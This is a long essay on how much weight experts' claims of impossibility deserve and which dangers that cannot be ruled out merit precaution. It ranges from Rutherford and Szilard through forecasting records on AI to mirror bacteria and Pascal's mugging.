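On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the next day's report in The Times.

Rutherford was discussing experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at atoms. A proton that enters a lithium nucleus can release far more energy than it brought with it. But at the energies then available, only about one proton in a billion did so, and the accelerator had to supply energy to all the rest, so he told his audience that "on the average" they could not expect to gain energy in this way. He was right about proton beams. The New York Times reported a more cautious version of the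 remark, limited to existing means and present knowledge. Two days after the speech, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, omitted these limits and reported simply that experiments had shown hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech and began to look for a way round it. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight, with no need for a beam. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, he gave two accounts of the discovery, one in which the idea came to him on the day he read The Times and another in which it came in October, after weeks of thought.

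Szilard now had a mechanism but no element that would make it work. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* claims that his concept succeeded the first time anyone tried it, in December 1942, but this leaves out years of failure with other elements. On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiments that revealed that uranium could be split. When Szilard heard about the experiments a few weeks later, he withdrew his letter.

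Szilard then had to convince other physicists. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, recounts how Enrico Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" Isidor Rabi, another physicist, asked what he meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility and, when Rabi pressed him, put the chance at 10 per cent. Many people would have taken "Nuts!" to mean that a chain reaction was impossible.

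Rutherford may not have been making a sincere forecast. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect, hoping to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* gives this some support, reporting that Rutherford feared someone might release the energy before nations had learned to live in peace. But his remarks make sense without a hidden motive, because what he said about proton beams was true. If Jenkin is wrong, others turned an accurate claim about that one method into a verdict on every method.

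### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into two kinds. A failure of nerve occurs when someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's examples include Newcomb and Bickerton. A failure of imagination occurs when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for important undiscovered ones. His examples of this include Comte and Rutherford.

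Someone else can correct a failure of nerve straight away by redoing the calculation, as any rocket engineer could have done for Bickerton. A failure of imagination is harder to correct because nobody can list the facts that are still missing. An expert can only state which assumption the verdict depends on, which for Rutherford was that every reaction would need its own particle from the beam.

Clarke's categories are less helpful before the outcome is known. Because aeroplanes now exist, we can say that Newcomb lost his nerve. If flight had needed a new metal, the same article would look like sound engineering. Clarke also proposed a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". Isaac Asimov, a fellow science-fiction writer, later added an exception, that distinguished elderly scientists are probably right when they reject an idea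 the public has taken up with great fervour.

It is more useful to ask what each speaker relied on. Comte relied on a supposed law, that light cannot reveal chemistry, which was false. Newcomb and Bickerton applied sound laws to particular designs when other designs were possible. Kelvin and Woolley gave opinions about engineering and money, which compilers of failed predictions then repeated as if they were claims about nature. Newspapers had treated Newcomb in the same way. *The Prospects for Flying*, a press summary of his 1903 article, said that his main difficulty rested on "a law of nature which we are bound to accept". None of these predictions failed because a well-tested law that covered the proposed machine turned out to be false.

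### Alarms and promises that failed

Predictions have also failed in the other direction. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist, found that water vapour condensing in very thin quartz tubes formed a liquid that was thicker and denser than ordinary water and froze at a much lower temperature. Boris Deryagin, an eminent physical chemist in Moscow, took up the research. In 1969 American scientists argued in *Science* that the liquid was a new form of water, which they called polywater, whose molecules had joined into a polymer.

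In October 1969 F. J. Donahoe, a physicist in Pennsylvania, warned in a letter to *Nature* that polywater might be more stable than ordinary water and convert any water it touched. He feared that if some escaped from a laboratory, it might turn the oceans into polymer and leave the Earth as lifeless as Venus. He called it "the most dangerous material on earth" and insisted that scientists treat it as dangerous until they had positive evidence that it was safe.

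But polywater did not exist. Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Laboratories, showed that the samples' infrared spectrum closely resembled that of human sweat, and chemical analysis found that they were full of ordinary impurities. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the strange properties. Donahoe's reasoning about what polywater would do was not foolish, but it started from a mistaken observation. Even before these tests, there was good evidence against the danger. Water has been condensing in the tiny pores of quartz sand and rock for billions of years, so if this process made a substance that could convert the sea, the sea should have been converted long ago.

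Early researchers in artificial intelligence made predictions that failed in a similar way. In a 1957 lecture, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although he later denied saying it.

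Simon and Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and they assumed that the same methods would reproduce ordinary human abilities. Like the Wrights, they were attempting something physically possible, but they misjudged how much work remained.

### Why lists of failures prove little

Famous errors are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong, because people choose them for being wrong. Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 ideas and were wrong about 50 of them, an error rate of 5 per cent. An author who collects 40 of those mistakes and two of the correct dismissals will have a list on which the experts were wrong 95 per cent of the time.

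Correct dismissals are easy to forget, since few people collect quotations from doubters who were right. Newcomb recalled that the United States Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and that people had ridiculed the scientists who rightly called the idea absurd. Doubters were also right about John Keely of Philadelphia, who spent more than twenty years promoting an engine that he claimed would run on energy from the "ether" and raised large sums from investors, including John Jacob Astor IV.

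People known for famous wrong predictions also made good ones that the lists leave out. Comte ruled out learning the chemical composition of stars, but in the same chapter he expected astronomers to measure the distances to some stars before long, and Friedrich Bessel measured one three years later. Kelvin dismissed aeroplanes in 1902, but that April *The Spectator* reported his belief that wireless telegraphy across the oceans would soon succeed, which it did. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb also doubted that steerable balloons would ever be an ordinary way to carry passengers and freight, and they never have been.

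Timing adds to the bias because a mistaken prediction of "never" fails on a documented date, while a correct one remains open. A single flight can refute the claim that people will never fly, but no single day can confirm that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine.

Some of the best quotations in lists of failed predictions may be invented. The most popular one from Simon Newcomb calls flight in machines heavier than air "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that books repeat it without a source. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, published once aeroplanes were making long journeys, quotes a better-documented passage. In that passage, Newcomb wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces would make long-distance flight practical. He was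 mistaken, but his claim covered only known means and left open what people might discover.

The choice of reference class matters even more. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion machines and for solutions to three famous geometry problems, including squaring the circle. In 250 years nobody has proved it wrong about any of them. Experts seem infallible if we count only decisions like this, and hopeless if we count only astronomers' opinions about engines. *Historical Perspective*, an account of Newcomb's mistake, appears on a website named after Bessler's wheel, a supposed perpetual motion machine of the eighteenth century. If his mistake alone justified believing in some other machine that experts reject, it would equally justify believing in that wheel.

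Newcomb himself wrote that the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" does not follow, because the wonders that arrived were seldom the ones people had long been looking for. His logic was right, even though he applied it to flying machines, which were soon built.

### What happens when someone keeps score

A fair test scores every forecast in a set made before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In a 2002 assessment by Richard Albright, a panel of judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both correct and on time. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications met both criteria, far more than in any other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady falls in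 the cost of computing, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

Shannon Fye and three colleagues (2013) compared several hundred technology forecasts from many sources. Forecasters who extrapolated from numbers were best at predicting when something would happen, while panels of experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too late as too early, so the study does not support a general rule that experts are too timid. The team had to interpret many vague forecasts to score them, so another team might have obtained somewhat different results.

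In 2022, Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous predictions, about 44 per cent of Asimov's were correct, 47 per cent of Clarke's and 24 per cent of Heinlein's. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong would lower Clarke's score to about 40 per cent. Clarke had accused scientists of failures of nerve, but at least half of his own scorable predictions were wrong. His record is still respectable, because many of the predictions were specific claims about events decades away, and random guesses would rarely be right.

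These studies mostly score predictions that something will happen, and none measures how often experts are right when they call something impossible. Measuring this fairly would require a complete set of such verdicts, including the unremarkable ones, and nobody appears to have assembled one. The studies do show that even when well-informed people consider a technology very likely, it can fail to arrive on time in about half of cases.

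### Forecasts about AI

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions went back to 1950, and more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This suggests that many forecasters chose dates that were soon enough to be exciting but late enough that a wrong prediction wouldn't embarrass them for years.

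The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, a result people often cite. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The predictions still cluster, but the paper does not show that expertise is useless.

More recent forecasts have underestimated the speed of progress, at least on tests. In 2022 the American Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to predict AI's results on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In 2025 the institute compared the forecasts with the results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability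 of about 25 per cent and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. For an AI gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

In another of the institute's studies, published in 2025, most of the biology and biosecurity specialists did not expect AI to match a team of top virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test until after 2030. When the researchers had a model tested, it already matched such a team. The institute's later panel of AI experts has also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

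These results are evidence against relying on experts' opinion that some AI capability is decades away. But they come from a few related tests over a few years, so one unexpectedly fast period could explain most of them. The institute also found no clear link between how accurate people's near-term predictions had been and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction.

Over the same period, other forecasts overestimated what AI would do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists, although AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan. In 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some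 without. Machine learning specialists had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 38 per cent, and economists had predicted 39 per cent. With the tools of early 2025, the work took 19 per cent longer. Newer tools may give a different result, but the forecasts were about the ones in the experiment.

Experts can underestimate AI in some ways and exaggerate it in others. A model can pass an examination years earlier than predicted and still help less in a workplace than people expected, because the examination leaves out much of the job. Anyone who cites a forecasting record therefore needs to say what was being forecast.

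### What an expert's "impossible" is worth

The history can still tell us how much weight to give a verdict of impossibility. The rules of probability give

odds after the verdict = odds before × *P*(verdict | impossible) / *P*(verdict | possible).

The odds here are that the thing is impossible, and the final ratio compares how often such an expert rejects impossible ideas with how often he rejects possible ones. Suppose someone starts with even odds. If physicists who invoke the conservation of energy reject 90 per cent of impossible machines and only 1 per cent of possible ones, their rejection raises her confidence that a machine is impossible from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent. If eminent outsiders reject 90 per cent of impossible machines but also 60 per cent of possible ones, their rejection raises it only to 60 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the cases above show which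 kind of expert more often rejects possible ideas. Newcomb would probably have rejected aeroplanes whether or not they could fly, because he never worked out where the limit lay.

An expert's verdict that a technology is impossible would be evidence that it is possible only if experts rejected possible ideas more often than impossible ones. Clarke's law is close to this claim, but nothing in the record supports it. A long list of failed predictions can therefore show that an expert's "impossible" is almost no evidence against a technology, but it can't show that the technology is likely.

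Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies the lesson to AI in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), where he warns against trying to avoid catastrophe by "betting against human ingenuity". This is sound safety advice, because someone who relies on a technology never arriving should have a better reason than that nobody knows how to build it. But predictions that people would succeed in building a technology have often failed too, as Simon and Newell's did, and even when such a prediction is correct, we can't infer from it whether the technology will do harm.

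Szilard's idea of a chain reaction made an atomic bomb worth worrying about in the autumn of 1933. He identified a process and the kind of element that would sustain it, which gave physicists something to look for. His idea would have deserved the same attention even if Rutherford had been right about everything he had ever said.

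## Which dangers that cannot be ruled out deserve attention?

Szilard could describe how his chain reaction would work. Many feared disasters come with no such description, and the only reason people give for taking them seriously is that nobody has ruled them out. But almost anything people do could lead to a disaster that nobody has ruled out. A new medicine might kill its users after twenty years, a new gadget might turn out to suit terrorists, and almost any decision might start a quarrel that ends in war. Someone who avoided every act that might have a terrible result could do nothing, which might also have terrible results.

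Sven Ove Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) examines mere possibility arguments, which go straight from "A can lead to B" to a decision about A. Optimists use them as often as pessimists do. A pessimist might argue that we should stop nanotechnology because it might lead to devices that control people's minds, and an optimist might argue that we should speed it up because it might lead to devices that clear blocked arteries.

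Hansson doesn't think such arguments always fail. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down, because he loses nothing by doing so. Someone might also want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, on the grounds that they might prove toxic after many years. That case is different because the devices might cure people whom existing treatments can't help.

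### Looking for the opposite argument

Only a few of the possibilities people could invent reach public debate, and these are often the ones that the best-organised campaigners prefer. Hansson therefore proposes two tests that make people look for opposing arguments.

In the test of alternative effects, an assessor looks for an opposite effect of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important. For example, some people feared that armies would attack with flying robots the size of insects. If such robots are possible, states could also use them to watch one another, which might make war less likely. A critic could answer that terrorists would use them too, and a defender could reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson leaves this dispute open. An equally plausible and important opposite effect cancels the original argument, but it does not show that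 anyone should build the technology.

In the test of alternative causes, the assessor checks whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. For example, critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. But the world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine, and any useful new technology could create another, so the risk of a divide is no special reason to stop nanotechnology. Hoped-for benefits can fail the test too. Nanotechnology might one day make desalination cheap, but so might biotechnology, and until someone outlines a method, the hope is a reason for research in general rather than for research on nanotechnology.

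These tests require only comparing two possibilities, which people can often do even when they can't put a number on either. The tests also depend on the assessor's honesty, since a determined advocate can always imagine an opposite effect and call it equally plausible.

Research can sometimes settle whether a danger that cannot be ruled out deserves attention. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* discusses the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Nobody can prove that it has never done so in any child. But researchers have found no difference in how often autism occurs in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. There is therefore no more reason to suspect the vaccine than to suspect riding a merry-go-round, and it is equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism.

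### Three signs of a serious possibility

Hansson suggests three further criteria for possibilities that these tests do not rule out. A danger is more serious if it is novel, if its effects have no limit in space or time, and if it would interfere with a complex system in balance.

Each criterion has a reason. If something is novel, there is no record from which to work out a rate or a natural-event bound. If its effects are unlimited, nobody will be left unharmed to repair the damage or learn from it. Complex systems such as the climate, ecosystems and the world economy are hard to predict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes our knowledge of them as severely limited, partly because each is unique. Engineers can test a thousand valves until they break, but they can't test the climate this way because there is only one.

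Hansson gives no formula for combining the criteria, and they don't measure probability. In a later paper he made them the fourth step of a five-step procedure. The last step is to imagine looking back from each possible outcome and to choose a course of action that would still be defensible given what was known when the decision was made.

Hansson also warns that precautions can outlast their reasons. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily postponed some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the work with safeguards after a conference in February 1975, and decades of experience have supported that decision. Yet activists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects. In the early 1980s many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better blood tests later made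 a lifetime ban unnecessary, but Hansson reported in 2020 that many countries still had one. A precaution therefore does less harm if the people who adopt it also say what evidence would end it.

### When "if" becomes "then"

Attention is limited, and some philosophers think speculation about remote technologies wastes it. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argues that such speculation often starts with a technology that might one day exist and moves to a consequence that supposedly demands a response now. By that point the writer no longer treats the technology as hypothetical, and in Nordmann's words "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

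One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether refusing the treatment amounts to murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible before looking for ways to slow it.

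Nordmann also objected to attempts to shift the burden of proof. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it seemed at least as unwarranted to assume that artificial intelligence was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. Nordmann took this to mean that whenever we can't be sure something is impossible, we must take it seriously. He blamed part of the confusion on the idea that engineers can build whatever the laws of nature allow, which fails to distinguish physical possibility from technical feasibility.

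Nordmann was right about the logic, but his judgement of what is incredible has proved only partly right. He criticised the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the draft suggested that at this rate they might match natural speech by 2020. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported an implant that turned a patient's attempted speech into text at 62 words per minute, about 40 per cent of the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but not absurdly so. But the implant decodes the brain signals for moving the mouth and tongue, so it does not contradict Nordmann's claim that no existing trend led to reading thoughts.

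Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to him in 2008. She argued that if ethicists discussed only likely developments, scientists would have no ethical guidance on the unlikely ones, and ethicists could not pursue some of the most important projects in their field. An unlikely event can be so bad that the best policy includes preparing for it. In her view, ethicists should focus on how to protect what matters most, and asking whether a subject is speculative distracts from that.

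Roache's example of an extremely unlikely catastrophe was the Large Hadron Collider, which Hansson later cited as a fear that people could dismiss because of cosmic rays. Physicists counted the cosmic rays because they took the danger seriously, so the example supports both Roache and Hansson. Roache deliberately left aside Nordmann's complaint that the slide from "if" to "then" makes remote events look more probable than they are. A writer can satisfy both Roache and Nordmann by keeping the "if", saying how likely it is, and then asking how much the outcome matters.

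How much practical advice people can draw from speculation also depends on its purpose. The Oxford Martin School points out that ethicists who write about fantastical technologies are sometimes forecasting and sometimes doing a thought experiment, and need to be clear about which. A story about a pill that makes everyone moral can test a theory of free will even if nobody could ever make the pill, but a health ministry can't act on it.

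### Plausibility as a condition for precaution

A similar dispute arises in law and policy. According to the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. Without some limit, the principle would apply to any threat someone could imagine, so philosophers have tried to say which threats qualify.

The bioethicist David Resnik argued in 2003 that the precautionary principle is compatible with science if the threat is plausible and the precautions are reasonable. He thought scientists could judge a threat's plausibility without estimating its probability, for example by asking whether it fits established knowledge and resembles anything that has happened before. Whether a precaution is reasonable also depends on costs and values, which science alone can't settle.

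Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, proposed stricter conditions in 2006. He adapted them from John Rawls's account of when it is rational to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner would apply that rule only when people have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about what more they might gain from the other options, and when those options could have unacceptable outcomes. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people don't have to plan for fanciful ones.

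These conditions are in some tension, because calling an outcome realistic already involves a rough judgement of its probability. But people can make that judgement without a reliable number. A doctor may not know whether a new drug has a 1 or a 10 per cent chance of damaging the liver, but still know that liver damage is a realistic worry and that the patient changing into another species is not.

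Roache saw another difficulty with requiring threats to be credible. Supporters of the precautionary principle usually regard it as more cautious than weighing costs against benefits. But if it covers only credible threats, it may ignore a very improbable disaster that a cost-benefit analyst would prepare for because the loss would be so large. A plausibility condition therefore has to exclude unsupported claims without excluding threats merely because they are unlikely.

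Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues for a lower standard of proof in policy than in science. Scientists expect anyone who claims that a phenomenon exists to prove it, which keeps errors out of textbooks. A regulator who waited for that level of proof would ignore early signs that a chemical was dangerous. Hansson wants scientists to judge the quality of early evidence just as carefully, but to ask only whether it is strong enough to justify a precaution.

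### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a good test of these ideas because nobody has made one, no known physical law forbids them, and scientists can say in some detail how they might do harm. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars, including those in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms. It would behave chemically just like an ordinary bacterium if the molecules around it were also reversed, but in our world it would live among molecules of the usual forms.

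Much of biology depends on molecules fitting together, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit where the normal one does, just as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. The immune system detects many bacteria by the shape of their molecules. Some immune cells also have to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces before the body can mount a full response, and our enzymes are bad at cutting mirror proteins. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and the microbes that normally eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment like an invasive species, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Most antibiotics would not work on them. Doctors might develop new drugs and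 vaccines for people, but probably could not protect every other species at risk.

The mismatch also protects us in some ways. A mirror virus would be harmless, because a virus needs a cell to copy it and our cells could not read its genes. Mirror versions of many bacterial toxins would not fit their targets in the body either. But a bacterium copies itself, so it can do damage if it finds food and grows faster than the body can remove it. People with severely weakened immune systems can die from bacteria that do little harm to anyone else.

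Chemists have already made some of the parts of a mirror cell. In 2021 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China reported a mirror version of a DNA-copying enzyme, 775 amino acids long, and used it to assemble a mirror gene of about 1,500 letters. The next year it used another mirror enzyme to make mirror copies of the RNA molecules at the core of the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins. But the smallest genome on which biologists have grown a free-living cell has about 531,000 letters. A mirror cell would also need hundreds of different proteins and a membrane, all working together, and nobody has reported building even an ordinary cell from separate molecules. WHO says that nobody has reported a reproducing mirror organism and that one could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

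On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that a 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards this. The group said that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless "compelling evidence" emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so the precaution need not be permanent. They also invited other experts to find mistakes in their analysis.

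### Objections and policy

A mirror bacterium might find enough food to grow, despite the objection that it would starve. Most of the sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for it, which would certainly slow it down. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and a mirror bacterium that used sunlight could make its own sugars from carbon dioxide. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that a population with no predators might grow despite scarce food, and that someone could engineer mirror bacteria to digest ordinary nutrients. Much of the danger depends on how fast a mirror bacterium would grow in soil or in blood, which is still unknown.

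In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. The body is slow to break down mirror molecules, which could make them good drugs but could also make mirror bacteria dangerous. Zhu's point about feasibility is compatible with the 2024 warning, which also describes the technology as at least a decade away, but it does count against stopping work now on molecules that can't reproduce.

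The practical disagreement is over where research should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes meetings planned for that September, in Manchester and at the US National Academies, to discuss where to draw red lines. WHO reports that some scientists would draw the line at the mirror ribosome. A laboratory that had one could make long mirror proteins far more easily than by joining amino acids chemically, which would help drug developers. It would also have one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. By contrast, the National Academies' workshop record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), describes the original concern as applying to bacteria that can sustain and reproduce themselves.

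Most policy on mirror life so far consists of recommendations and voluntary limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, with possible regulation of key enabling technologies later. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms. In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could make it cheaper and accessible to more people. The Biologist reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is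 now trying to make mirror bacteria.

The concern about mirror bacteria holds up under Hansson's tests. Nobody has suggested an equally plausible way for the bacteria to prevent a catastrophe, and WHO sees few benefits that chemists could not get by other means. Since mirror bacteria can't evolve naturally, not making them would remove the danger. They are novel, they could spread without limit, and they would disturb both ecosystems and immune systems. They also nearly meet Gardiner's conditions, because there are no reliable probabilities and little to gain from taking the risk. This is a strong case for not building a mirror bacterium and for studying the danger with harmless mirror molecules, but a weaker one for banning the molecules, because patients could lose useful drugs.

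### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The philosopher Huw Price proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors apply this principle when they investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, so the prosecution carries the heavier burden of proof. Price concludes that when the feared loss is enormous, the burden should fall mainly on those who want to dismiss the danger.

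An expected-loss calculation, which multiplies probability by harm as Kent did for the Brookhaven collider, shows how the rule works. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss *L*, and that a precaution costing *C* would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above

*p* = *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose that giving up a line of research would halve the chance of some disaster, but 1,000 people would die for lack of treatments the research would have produced. If the disaster would kill 8,000 people, giving up the research is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is more than 1 in 4. If it would kill all 8 billion people alive, a million times as many, the threshold falls to 1 in 4 million. The threshold also depends on how much is lost by taking the precaution, so a danger too improbable to justify a ban may still justify paying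 a few specialists to study it for a year.

Price suggests using the risk of a commercial flight as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a danger to the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

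The airline figure is crude by his own rule. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, while the same chance of losing an airliner with 150 people on board is an expected loss of 0.000015 lives. The risk to humanity would have to be about 1 in 500 trillion to match the airliner's expected loss. Anyone who sets a limit also has to say what it covers, because a 1 in 10 million chance per flight still means an accident somewhere every few months.

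Hansson doubts that we should always choose the option with the lowest expected loss. A seat belt law expected to cut a region's road deaths from 400 a year to 300 will almost certainly save about 100 people a year, because chance effects even out over many accidents. He contrasts this with a one-off choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first option has half the expected deaths, but nobody knows which will kill fewer people, because chance effects can't even out in a single case. The same is true of extinction, which can happen only once. This weakens the usual argument for multiplying probability by harm, but it is no reason to ignore a large danger. Someone who cares especially about avoiding the worst case would take more precautions than expected losses alone would justify.

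### Pascal's mugging

Price's rule brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging, because someone can lower the threshold as far as he likes by inventing a worse outcome. Bostrom illustrated the problem in a 2009 dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with much more than it contains. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

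One reply is that bigger claims deserve lower probabilities. Suppose a stranger says that you alone can decide the fate of a trillion people. The economist Robin Hanson argued that very few people could ever be in such a position. The chance that you are one of them falls about as fast as the number of people at stake rises, so the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. This argument works against invented powers, but less well against a physical danger to everyone alive today, because the number of people at stake is known.

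People can also put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be. In the example above, if nothing counts as worse than the loss of 8 billion lives, the threshold can't fall below 1 in 4 million, whatever a campaigner imagines. Those who also count future generations will reject that limit, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson points out that without any limit, some options may have no well-defined expected value. For example, an option might have a 1 in 2 chance of 2 deaths, a 1 in 4 chance of 4 deaths, a 1 in 8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the total is infinite, and we can't use expected deaths to tell which of two such options is worse.

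A simpler answer is to ignore all probabilities below some fixed level, but many small risks can add up to a large one. Regulators often use such a cut-off for individual deaths, and Hansson reports that the usual proposals are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. If a million separate projects each have a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and regulators approve each one because its own risk is negligible, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. A cut-off therefore has to apply to a whole class of activities, and people will disagree about what belongs in the class.

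Hansson's test of alternative effects is often enough to decide the case, as it was for the dropped pencil. Another magician might just as well reward Pascal for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel unless he has evidence for one of them. For the same reason, it is wrong to call every warning about a huge loss a Pascal's mugging. If someone has a worked-out mechanism and thinks that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance, her argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability, and a critic has to show that 1 per cent is far too high.

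### Treating uncertainty as safety

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a danger they can't estimate as if it were small. In March 2023 the American economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody could foresee the effects of advanced AI. He argued that catastrophe was a remote possibility, but so was every other future people tried to describe. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen was moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", and called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. If an alien spaceship were approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring.

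Alexander was right about the inference. Each ticket in a large lottery is unlikely to win, but some ticket will. Similarly, every detailed story about a new technology can be improbable while the stories that end badly make up a large share of the total. Cowen also had arguments that don't depend on this inference and need separate answers. He thought that halting progress had its own dangers, and that people could not have foreseen the effects of printing either but were right to adopt it.

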